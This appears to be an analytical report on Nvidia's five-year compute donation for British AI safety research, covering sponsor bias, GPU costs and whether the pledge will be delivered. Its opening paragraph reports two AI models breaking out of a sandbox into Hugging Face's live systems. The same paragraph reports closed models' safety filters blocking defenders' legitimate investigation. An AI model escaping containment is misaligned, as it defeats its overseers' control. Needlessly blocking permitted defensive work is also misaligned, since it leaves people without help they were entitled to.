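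The alliance's best evidence is the attack on Hugging Face that July, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and into the company's live systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This is a good argument for giving defenders open models, but it doesn't settle whether such models help defenders more than attackers, who can download the same weights.

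OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not joined the alliance, and Muncaster found no clear reason why. All three had backed an earlier group with Nvidia, the Coalition for Secure AI, described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024), so they don't refuse to work with Nvidia on security in general. They more likely stayed out because the alliance campaigns against reliance on closed providers, and they are the biggest ones.

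John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that many such initiatives are attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate. If he is right, the British research could be valuable to Nvidia for reasons largely unrelated to sales. Regulators would give more weight to a benchmark from Oxford or UCL than to one from an alliance of vendors, and the security of open models is one of the pledge's three themes.

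### Huang on risk, regulation and slowing down

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had taken a side in the argument about AI risk well before the pledge. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says about AI, and argued that safe development has to happen in the open. In December 2025 he warned that separate AI laws in each American state would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia itself had called the Biden administration's plan to ration chips "misguided" in January 2025.

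The argument sharpened in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Huang's suggestion that the laboratories' alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. On 15 September the two men spoke one after the other at a Salesforce event in San Francisco. Huang called safety the top priority but an engineering problem, and denied that it requires slower development. He thought companies could manage the risks with good enough testing and should not release anything they had not shown to be safe. He said no new laws were needed because the market already exerted control (정 (2026), *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, gives the fullest account). According to the Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), he urged developers to "run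 as fast as you can".

Huang's tone varied with the occasion. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but a few weeks later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A few days after that he said that unsafe laboratories should shut, cited civil and criminal liability for rogue agents, and said he was not opposed to regulation (Roach 2026, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*). These remarks conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Huang wants companies to hold back unsafe products and the courts to punish those that don't, but he doesn't want a new law that slows everyone down.

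Jensen Huang made the argument closest to the pledge in December. He argued to the Senate Banking Committee that open models help researchers "examine and improve AI, including its safety and security", and that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

The pledge fits these views. If safety is an engineering problem, computing for engineers is the right gift, and their success would weaken the case for slowing down. Huang may sincerely believe all of this. But he has also said that AI leaders who warn of doomsday must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). A reader who discounts their warnings for that reason should also discount a chip seller's reassurance.

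### Four ways a funder can shape research

A funder can influence research without changing the results, by deciding which questions get money, supplying the tools, controlling what researchers publish, or giving them hope of another grant. Nvidia's announcement does not settle most of these points.

| Channel | What Nvidia has announced | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Three themes: secure agents, open models, threat mitigation | Who picks the projects |
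| Choice of tools | Nvidia chips; work with OpenShell and Sentry | Whether researchers may use rival safety tools |
| Publication | No stated right to review papers, and no stated freedom from review | Whether Nvidia may delay or block a paper |
| Expectation of renewal | $50 million a year for five years | How long each group's allocation lasts and who renews it |

Nvidia has already openly used its influence over the research questions by naming the themes. The themes are sensible, but they leave out research on whether companies should deploy certain agents at all and on how governments might enforce a slowdown, although little of that research needs many GPUs.

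Radar Digital describes reproducible evaluations "including work with" OpenShell and Sentry, wording that would also allow work with other tools.

Researchers' hope of having their computing allocations renewed is the hardest influence to detect. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on next year's allocation might put off the experiment most likely to embarrass the donor, and nobody else would know. Short allocations make this worse because they come up for renewal more often.

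### What medicine has learned about sponsors

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because companies pay for many trials of their own drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Across about 2,900 studies, sponsored ones reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

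The comparison is observational, so part of the gap could arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. Sloppy trials probably do not explain the gap, since the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks and rather better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which drug.

The choice of comparison is a more plausible cause. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) reviews trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, most of them paid for by a manufacturer. In 90% of the sponsored reports, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, but the drugs cannot all be better than each other. A sponsor can get this result without falsifying data, by giving the rival drug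 at an unhelpful dose or by measuring a side effect that its own drug avoids.

Contracts can also give a funder influence over publication. Kasenda and colleagues (2016) read the protocols of 647 industry-sponsored trials from the early 2000s. About 70% mentioned an agreement on publication rights, and most of those agreements let the company review a paper or object to it.

The largest effect of industry ties on researchers' conclusions comes from tobacco research. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The money may not have changed anyone's mind, because the companies could seek out scientists who already agreed with them. The choice of who receives Nvidia's computing is therefore at least as important as any pressure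 on them afterwards.

### The thinner evidence in AI

There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI safety research. What exists is a mixture of counts and cases.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention than before to problems after release, such as bias. This is decent evidence that commercial interests affect the choice of research questions. But it concerns companies' own staff, who are much closer to the business than a university group with donated GPUs.

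OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI compiled to test AI models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused its access, but Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open.

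The other case is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), which found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best gets a flattering score even when the ranking is fair. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta.

### How far this carries over to donated computing

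A drug company often designs the trial, holds the data and makes the product under test. Nvidia would do none of these things in, say, a study of how a language model expresses uncertainty. A figure of 1.27 would therefore greatly overstate the likely bias in most research that uses the donated computing, and for much of it the right figure may be close to 1.

The medical evidence applies much better when researchers compare OpenShell or Sentry with a rival. As with the antipsychotics, the outcome can depend on small choices. For example, a team that gets engineering help from Nvidia could easily, without meaning to cheat, test a well-tuned OpenShell against a rival product on its default settings. Bandyopadhyay's worry about benchmarks that reflect one company's tools concerns the same problem at an earlier stage, when researchers decide which attacks to count.

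Research on open-weight models falls in between. Nvidia doesn't make most of the models, but it has campaigned on how governments should treat them, so the framing of a paper's conclusions deserves more scrutiny than its measurements. In the Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, conclusions matched the results less often when a company had funded the study.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders can say that general-purpose computing doesn't determine what researchers find. A GPU does the same calculations whoever paid for it, and a group could use donated hours to show that OpenShell fails. They are right, and this is a real advantage over a grant for a particular study. It addresses the concern about results, but not about which projects get hours.

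They can also point out that most of the computing is for the wider safety community. Many independent groups are harder to steer than three institutions, and some would surely look for faults in Nvidia's products. But sharing the computing among many groups protects independence only if someone other than Nvidia chooses them. A small charity with no other source of GPUs also has more to lose from offending Nvidia than Oxford does.

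The most persuasive reply is that AISI already depends on the companies it tests for access to their models, and it still published unflattering accounts of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. However, AISI has advantages that a university group lacks. The government pays its staff, and if a company cut off its access, ministers would notice and the company would look as if it had something to hide, whereas a doctoral student's loss of GPU-hours would not make the news.

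### Safeguards that would answer the objection

Nvidia has not signed the contracts yet, so it could still adopt protections at little cost to itself.

- Independent allocation. A public body such as UKRI or AISI chooses the projects, and Nvidia has no vote.
- Freedom to publish. Nvidia may see a paper early to fix a security hole, for at most 90 days, but cannot block it. The promise has to cover software licences as well. The database company Oracle has long forbidden users to publish performance tests without its consent.
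- Freedom to use other tools. Researchers can run any safety software that works on the machines, including OpenShell's competitors.
- Long allocations. A group gets enough hours for a whole project at the start, so it need not please anyone halfway through.
- Disclosure. Every paper names the donor, and a public list shows who received how much.

Suppose a team wants to know whether OpenShell stops supply-chain attacks better than a rival sandbox. It plans 3,000 runs with each product and 3,000 with neither. On the earlier assumptions, the agents would need between 2,500 and 25,000 GPU-hours, and a UKRI panel awards 25,000. Before the first run, the team publishes its list of attacks and its scoring rules. It also invites each maker to choose the settings for its own product, so that neither is tested at a disadvantage, as rival drugs were in the antipsychotic trials. Both makers see the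 results 90 days before publication. The paper is published even if OpenShell loses, and the same panel judges the team's next application.

A similar arrangement has worked for decades at the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which was founded in 1980 and studies the harm done by air pollution. The American environmental regulator and the motor industry each provide about half of its core money, but neither chooses the studies, and the institute publishes the results whichever side they favour. When industry groups disputed two influential studies linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute had outside scientists reanalyse the original data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the findings, although the carmakers would have wanted a different result.

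The institute has two funders with opposed interests, whereas Nvidia would be the only donor here. Selecting projects independently also doesn't change the themes the donor chose. In 2019 Amazon co-funded an American research programme on fairness in AI. The National Science Foundation chose which projects to fund, but the legal scholar Yochai Benkler still objected that the foundation was lending Amazon its legitimacy. Nvidia's contracts can't fully resolve this problem, but UKRI could by using its own budget to fund research on the questions Nvidia left out, starting with whether some agents should be sold at all.

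## How much computing $50 million a year buys

At the prices cloud companies advertised in November 2026, $50 million would rent about 1,460 of Nvidia's H100 chips day and night for a year, or about 610 of its newer B300s. That would be an enormous amount of computing for a university group used to four GPUs. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, would use that many GPU-hours in under three days.

### The calculation

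A year has 8,760 hours, so

GPUs running all year = annual value ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760)

At a rounded price of $3 per GPU-hour, $50 million buys 16.7 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,900 GPUs all year. At $2 it would run about 2,850 GPUs, and at $6 about 950.

Prices depend on the chip and on whether the customer rents it on demand or reserves it. The H100 dates from 2022, and the H200 is a version of it with more memory. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. On-demand customers can stop renting at any time, while customers who reserve commit to a fixed period and usually pay less. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives the median posted price of each chip across dozens of providers.

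Posted prices are often higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October, when the advertised median was $3.53, though the two measures draw on different data. The largest clouds advertise much higher prices. Amazon charged $55.04 an hour in September for a machine with eight H100s, or $6.88 per GPU, according to Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026). The other prices in the table are Sarı's medians for November.

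| Chip and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $50 million | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | 18.2 million | 2,080 |
| H100, reserved | $3.26 | 15.3 million | 1,750 |
| H100, on demand | $3.92 | 12.8 million | 1,460 |
| H100, Amazon's list price | $6.88 | 7.3 million | 830 |
| H200, on demand | $4.61 | 10.8 million | 1,240 |
| B200, on demand | $7.99 | 6.3 million | 710 |
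| B300, reserved | $5.02 | 10.0 million | 1,140 |
| B300, on demand | $9.32 | 5.4 million | 610 |

A B200 costs about twice as much per hour as an H100, but Nvidia rates it at about 2.3 times the speed on the arithmetic most used in training. At that speed, the 710 B200s would do about a tenth more work than the 1,460 H100s. The number of GPUs is therefore a poor measure of computing unless Nvidia also names the chip.

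### What moves the answer

The number of chips $50 million buys depends most on the choice of price list. In early November, Sarı found on-demand H200s priced from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft's Azure. The money would keep about 2,730 H200s running all year at Beam's price, or about 410 at Azure's. Nvidia named Microsoft as a partner for its earlier British data centres, so the higher price could plausibly apply.

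The $50 million may also cover costs other than GPU time. Sarı warns that storage, networking and terms of service need checking separately from the hourly price. If storage, networking and technical support took a fifth of the money, the remaining $40 million would pay for about 1,170 H100s at the on-demand price.

Idle time reduces the figure again. If researchers used only 70% of the hours on 1,460 reserved GPUs, they would get the work of about 1,020. But they could rent more GPUs for the same money if they accepted interruptions. Cloud companies sell "spot" capacity, which they can take back at short notice, at a discount of about 46% for chips of the H100's generation. At that discount, $50 million would rent about 2,700 H100s. Spot capacity suits agent evaluations well, because they consist of many separate runs and researchers can restart the ones that stop.

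The effect of time is harder to predict. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the contract price of an H100 rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. People in the industry used to assume that renting a given chip would get cheaper every year, and for a while it did. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how hard it was to find GPUs that winter. By November, Sarı could confirm free machines in only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings, although many providers did not publish their stock.

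If prices keep rising, researchers would do better with a fixed block of machines than with a fixed sum each year. But Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, has already shipped, so a block of H100s would be outdated well before the pledge ends. A contract could protect researchers from both rising prices and outdated machines by guaranteeing a minimum number of GPU-hours and requiring new machines halfway through.

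Together, these uncertainties produce a more than fourfold range. If Nvidia values H100s at Amazon's list price, a fifth of the money goes on storage and support, and researchers use 70% of the hours, they get the equivalent of about 465 GPUs running all year. If Nvidia uses the price of completed rentals and counts only GPU time toward the pledge, and the machines are busy 95% of the time, researchers get the equivalent of about 1,980. Both estimates fit the wording of the announcement, and outsiders can't narrow the range much until Nvidia and its partners agree terms. Stating the pledge in GPU-hours of a named chip would remove most of the doubt.

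### Isambard-AI and other public computing

The best British comparison is Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, arranged in groups of four, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Each GH200 combines a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor, so it counts as roughly one H100. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, ranks the computer 15th in the world and describes it as occupying a room half the size of a tennis court.

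Nvidia's $50 million a year would add the equivalent of about 27% of Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer, at the on-demand H100 price, or 38% at the price of completed rentals. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which seems to show the cheapest offer for each chip, lists Isambard-AI's own chip, the GH200, at $2.29 an hour. At that price the share would be 46%. The added computing would be reserved for safety research.

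Renting also costs more per GPU-hour than building a machine as large as Isambard-AI, which the government could do but few universities could. Olson puts the cost of Isambard-AI at £225 million, or about $300 million. Over five years at full capacity, the machine provides 239 million GPU-hours, or $1.26 per GPU-hour. That may leave out some running costs, but *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guidance page, puts total public investment in Isambard-AI and Cambridge's Dawn at about £350 million by 2030. Even if Isambard-AI had received all of it, the cost would be about $1.90 per GPU-hour, less than half the advertised rental price of an H100.

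Koopman writes that the donated computing would otherwise be difficult to fund publicly. The difficulty would be persuading ministers to reserve so much computing for one field, rather than finding the money. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), the programme that includes Isambard-AI, began with £250 million, and the government has since promised more than £1 billion to expand it, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Nvidia's whole pledge equals about a fifth of that expansion.

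Safety researchers can already apply to use Isambard-AI, but the larger awards are meant for other subjects. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to apply.

- Gateway gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months to researchers in universities, companies and other British organisations.
- Rapid Access gives up to 20,000 hours over the same period to small and medium-sized British organisations.
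- AI Open Access gives between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours over six or twelve months, for priorities such as materials, fusion, medicine and quantum technology.

AI safety is not a named priority for Open Access, although "AI-driven research" might cover some of it. That call closed in July 2026, according to *AI Open Access call*, and it provided no cash, so winners had to find other money to pay staff, as Nvidia's recipients will. Start-ups can also get computing time through the government's Sovereign AI Fund.

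A safety study that needs 100,000 hours is therefore too big for the first two routes and a poor fit for the third. Nvidia's computing could support studies of this size. At the on-demand H100 price, a year of Nvidia's computing equals about 1,275 of the largest Gateway awards, or nine of the largest Open Access awards.

Public computing should grow considerably during the pledge. Cambridge's Zenith has joined Isambard-AI in the programme (*AI Research Resource*), and Gateway users can apply for time on both (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). EPCC (2026), which will run Edinburgh's next national supercomputer, reports that it should open to users in early 2028, though it will serve all the sciences. Salmon notes that the government aims to make AIRR twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. Twenty Isambard-AIs would have about 109,000 chips, and a fixed block of 1,460 H100s would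 be little more than 1% of that. The government may reach that target late, but the pledge is much larger relative to the public machines of 2026 than to those planned for its final years.

### Budgets and training runs

AISI put its funding at about £66 million a year in 2025, or $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Nvidia's $50 million a year is nearly 60% of that, though AISI's budget also covers staff. Dina points out that five days before the British pledge, Nvidia had promised American science $1 billion over five years, four times as much, though for a wider range of work.

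Training runs are a better test of scale because they can also be measured in GPU-hours. Leading companies now disclose little about theirs, so the best comparisons are a year or two old. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Meta reported 31 million H100-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released earlier in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is nearly 350 million GPU-hours at the training speed assumed earlier, 400 trillion operations a second per GPU.

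The table compares these with the safety experiments worked out earlier, assuming 12.8 million H100-hours a year.

| Work | GPU-hours | How far one year's donation goes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 agent runs, with simulator and grader | 2,500–25,000 | 500 to 5,100 times |
| Full replay of the July incident, agents only | 75,000–750,000 | 17 to 170 times |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 14,000 | About 900 times |
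| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.8 million | More than 4 times |
| Llama 3.1, largest model | 31 million | 41% of one run |
| Grok 4 | About 350 million | Less than 4% of one run |

The whole five-year donation would cover less than a fifth of Grok 4's training, and the leading models of late 2026 probably took more to train. Training at this scale also needs many GPUs working together. Meta used up to 16,000 at once for Llama 3.1, about eleven times as many as the donation would provide.

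### What a capacity of this size supports

The donation is large for safety research. If a hundred groups shared it equally, each would have about 15 H100s running all year, while academic work typically uses four GPUs. A few groups could instead take turns using several hundred H100s and run experiments in a week that would otherwise take years. Researchers could repeat tests often enough to find behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs, test whether open-weight models' safeguards survive retraining, and build new safeguards into models with several billion parameters.

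They could even train a fairly large model of their own. The donation could pay for a training run as large as the one for DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open-weight models when it came out. The reported hours for that run exclude earlier experiments and failed attempts, though, and a similar model would now be well behind the best ones. The run would also use more than a fifth of the year's computing, leaving less for everyone else. It makes more sense as a rare shared project, perhaps to give safety researchers a model whose training data they know completely.

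The British start-up Cosine is already using part of Isambard-AI to train a large model for coding agents. "Access to Isambard enables the project, full stop," its co-founder Alistair Pullen told NVIDIA. He was speaking to the company whose chips he uses, but his point is plausible for any small team that lacks only computing power.

The choice of chip matters for the largest open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Storing it takes 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each or four B300s with 288 gigabytes each, and processing text requires additional memory. A group that wants to test such a model as an agent might therefore prefer 610 B300s to 1,460 H100s, while a group that works with small models would usually choose the H100s.

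### What the donation costs Nvidia

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products sold, so hardware that Nvidia sells for $100 costs it about $25 to supply. The $25 excludes research, marketing and other overheads, which a donation of this size would hardly change.

Nvidia does not normally sell GPU-hours, so the margin doesn't apply to the whole $50 million. A cloud company's price also covers buildings, electricity, staff and profit. If Nvidia's hardware accounts for half the price, Nvidia could supply it for about $6.3 million and pay the other $25 million in cash, for a total of $31.3 million a year. If its partners took their whole payment in hardware priced at $50 million, the cost would fall to $12.6 million. If Nvidia paid the full public rate in cash, it would spend the full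 $50 million, though it might get some of that back when the partners bought more chips.

These sums assume that Nvidia could make extra chips for the donation. If customers want more chips than it can supply, each one it donates is one it can't sell. Demand may well exceed supply, since data centre revenue rose 110% in a year. The donation could then appear as a small expense in Nvidia's accounts but cost it nearly the stated value in lost sales. Either way, the yearly cost is small for Nvidia, which takes in $50 million in an hour or two.

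## Whether the pledge is new money and will be delivered

Nvidia can easily afford the pledge, but Dina raised two doubts about it on the day of the announcement. Nvidia had announced several large sums that month without explaining how they related to one another, so it might already have counted the $250 million in another total. Also, no cloud company had yet signed a contract to supply the computing.

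### Nvidia's other announcements that month

On 8 October, five days before the date on the British press release, Nvidia committed $1 billion to American science over five years. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) lists its uses as university research, American quantum computing, and cloud providers that serve government needs. Nvidia did not disclose how much each will get. The British donation can't be part of this sum because the sum is for American science.

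The American pledge does show how easily the same money can be announced twice. On the same day, the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium supporting the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts Nvidia's share at $1 billion. This is almost certainly the same $1 billion, so adding the two announcements together would count it twice.

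The European figures are harder to interpret. In Paris on 13 October, Jensen Huang said Nvidia would announce $2 billion of European investments within a week, on top of $8 billion over the past year. *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the $8 billion. In Berlin on 21 October, Huang put the year's total at nearly $10 billion and said Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 startups in the past week. The summary line of trend's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026) combines these into $10 billion for 14 startups. That would be about $700 million each, which is implausible given that Boltz's entire funding round was $110 million.

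Nvidia has not said whether the British donation counts towards the $2 billion, or published a breakdown of the $8 billion. The donation probably doesn't count, because Huang was describing investments, which normally bring Nvidia a stake, and it would be odd to include five years of future computing in a total for the past year. But McHugh (2026), in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*, reports that the $10 billion went to "startups and partners", which could include the donation, since Nvidia would be paying its cloud partners for the computing. If Nvidia did include it, the donation would make up an eighth of the $2 billion.

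The donation could also overlap with an older promise. In September 2025 Nvidia committed £2 billion to British startups, which it said would bring capital and "advanced AI infrastructure" to researchers and companies in cities including London and Oxford (NVIDIA, 2025). Computing for Oxford and UCL would fit that description. If Nvidia counted the donation, worth about £190 million, towards the £2 billion, it would make up nearly a tenth of the total.

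Double counting of this kind would make Nvidia's total commitment to Britain look larger than it is, but researchers would get the same number of GPU-hours. They would lose out if Nvidia counted help it already gives them toward the pledge. The groups behind BOLD have received academic grants and computing from Nvidia for some time. Suppose Nvidia already gives British safety researchers $5 million of computing a year (an invented figure). If it moved that help into the pledge, they would get only $45 million a year more than before. Nvidia could remove this doubt by publishing what it gave them in the year before the pledge.

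### AMD's pledge

AMD had made a larger pledge four months earlier, at London Tech Week in June 2026. It promised up to £2 billion to Britain over five years, including direct stakes in startups. Dina points out that Nvidia pledged nothing at that event.

AMD's headline figure is about ten times the value of Nvidia's donation, but AMD pledged "up to" that amount, so it could spend £500 million and still keep its word. Nvidia has named a fixed amount. The two pledges also cover different things, and AMD's investments in startups are more comparable to the £2 billion Nvidia pledged in September 2025, which had no end date.

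In its memorandum with Oxford, AMD agreed only to explore providing up to £5 million of computing for BOLD. Nvidia's offer to the whole AI safety field is nearly 40 times as large and more firmly worded, but neither company had signed a binding supply contract when it announced its offer.

### Nvidia's record in Britain

Nvidia made five sets of promises to Britain in 2025, some jointly with other companies. Most information about what followed comes from Nvidia.

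| Promise | Due | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: research tools, 6G access and training for universities | No date given | 6G testbeds at four universities; new courses for participants from more than 30 |
| June 2025: partners' data centres, with 4,000 GPUs from Nebius and 10,000 from Nscale | End of 2026 for Nscale | Nebius opened a site in Surrey; a larger plan replaced Nscale's |
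| September 2025: £2 billion for startups | No date given | Several investments, but no total in Nvidia's 2026 progress report |
| September 2025: up to £11 billion of data centres with up to 120,000 GPUs | End of 2026 | One site for about 24,000 GPUs badly delayed; no count of GPUs installed elsewhere in the progress report |
| September 2025: £500 million for Nscale | No date given | Nvidia became a shareholder |

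The June 2025 memoranda with the British government were modest. According to UKTN's *What is in the UK-NVIDIA deal?* (2025), Nvidia would support a group of universities with AI tools and training, and give researchers access to its platform for developing 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. A year later, Nvidia could cite the testbeds and two new courses it taught in May 2026. Apprentices in England can also take its courses through the training company QA. Nvidia seems to have done roughly what it promised in the memoranda, although they set few targets to measure it against.

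The startup money is harder to judge. Nvidia's five planned British investments of October 2026 presumably count towards the £2 billion, and Boltz's funding round followed in November. Nvidia also reports that British membership of Inception, its support programme for startups, rose by 50% in a year, but a company can join Inception without receiving any of the £2 billion. Without a deadline or a running total, outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia is on course.

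NVIDIA (2025) did set a deadline for the data centre plan, promising that Nscale, CoreWeave, Microsoft and others would build and operate the sites by the end of 2026. David Hogan, a Nvidia vice-president, told reporters that Nscale would install 60,000 of the 120,000 GPUs. He also said the £11 billion included land, power and running costs as well as chips, according to City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal*. Other companies were therefore always going to do much of the spending.

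The best-known site is at Loughton in Essex, where Nscale was to build a supercomputer for Microsoft. Its electricity connection was due by the end of 2026, but Nscale has now learned that it will not come until the 2030s. The BBC's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Microsoft has ended its involvement. Microsoft declined to comment, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) notes that Reuters gave no reason for the withdrawal. Nscale says it is still committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

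Loughton accounted for about a fifth of the 120,000 GPUs, and its failure is not evidence that the rest are late. NVIDIA reported in mid-2026, six months before the deadline, that CoreWeave was building in Britain and that seven more cloud partners planned to, but "building" does not show how far the work had progressed.

Nvidia's own investment in Nscale went more smoothly. Huang announced the £500 million in September 2025, and Nscale listed Nvidia among its investors later that month. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, still described Nscale as backed by Nvidia in October 2026.

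This record suggests that Nvidia does well when it can use its own staff, software and cash. The large disappointment came where a partner had to find land and power, and Nvidia would also rely on partners to deliver its donation.

### Whether the partners can supply it

The donation needs far less electricity than Loughton would have. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, and cooling and other equipment might add 30%. For the 1,460 H100s that $50 million would rent at the median on-demand price, the demand is

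1,460 × 1.3 kilowatts × 1.3 ≈ 2.5 megawatts

The long wait for new grid connections is a poor reason to expect the pledge to fail, because the donated machines would use so little power that a partner could fit them into a data centre that already has it. NVIDIA says Nebius alone expects three new British installations to reach 65 megawatts in 2027, and the donated machines would use less than 4% of that.

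A shortage of spare GPUs is a more serious obstacle. Cloud companies had few in November, and a partner with full data centres would have to turn away other customers or install more machines. It would have little reason to do either if Nvidia insisted on a large discount, but if Nvidia paid close to the market price, it would have no reason to prefer other customers to safety researchers.

The partners' finances are another risk. Nscale lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, Ingham reports, though it has agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion up to 2033. Its planned stock market listing could be at risk after Loughton, according to Wheatley (2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*). By 21 October CoreWeave's shares and bonds had fallen sharply, which raised fears that companies borrowing billions to buy Nvidia's chips might struggle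 to repay their debts (Basu, 2026, *Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI*).

If a provider went bankrupt in the third year, the effect on researchers would depend on how Nvidia had paid. If Nvidia paid monthly for the hours researchers used, it could move the remaining money to another provider. If it had paid in advance with chips, those chips would belong to the bankrupt provider, whose lenders would probably have first claim on them. Paying monthly and using two providers would protect researchers from most of this risk.

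Basu also reports that investors are scrutinising the "circular flow of money" in which Nvidia helps to finance the companies that buy its products. A sceptic could fairly describe the donation as a small part of that flow. This circularity might make delivery more likely, because partners short of cash would welcome a customer as creditworthy as Nvidia.

### From a pledge to a working account

Nvidia has to choose providers before researchers can run agents on the donated GPUs. This could take only weeks, because Nvidia already works with these companies and, as a private buyer, does not have to follow public procurement rules. But a quick choice is likely to favour whichever partner has spare machines, which may not be the one that best protects researchers from foreign interference.

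The parties then need at least two sets of contracts, one between Nvidia and the provider on the price and number of hours, and another between the provider and each university on who is responsible for data, damage and security. The university contracts could easily take longer than for most research, because cloud companies normally forbid customers to run malicious software or attack other computers, and many of the planned experiments involve agents doing that in simulation. A group that starts without written permission might have its account suspended mid-experiment.

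The computing hours also have to be allocated. Large awards usually need a public call, an application form, outside reviewers and a panel, which together take months, but a single official can approve a small trial award in days. Offering trial awards first would let groups learn how much computing they need before they apply for a million hours.

The closest precedent is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024 to give researchers computing from public supercomputers and from companies. Nvidia contributed $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its own cloud service. The foundation announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, a little over three months after the launch, and started them on public supercomputers that already had staff and a system for handling applications. The companies' contributions came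 into use later. A British programme that moved as fast would announce its first projects at the end of January 2027, but it would have to do so without supercomputers already staffed and set up to handle applications.

Nvidia's American pledge of October 2026 has a similar advantage, because Nvidia could give the computing to projects that American officials have already assessed for the Genesis Mission. The mission has launched hundreds of projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). In Britain, the quickest equivalent would be to use UKRI's application system for Isambard-AI. That machine can be put to use quickly. The government's Sovereign AI Fund opened in April 2026, and by June it had given several startups time on Isambard-AI, one of which, Doubleword, already had early results.

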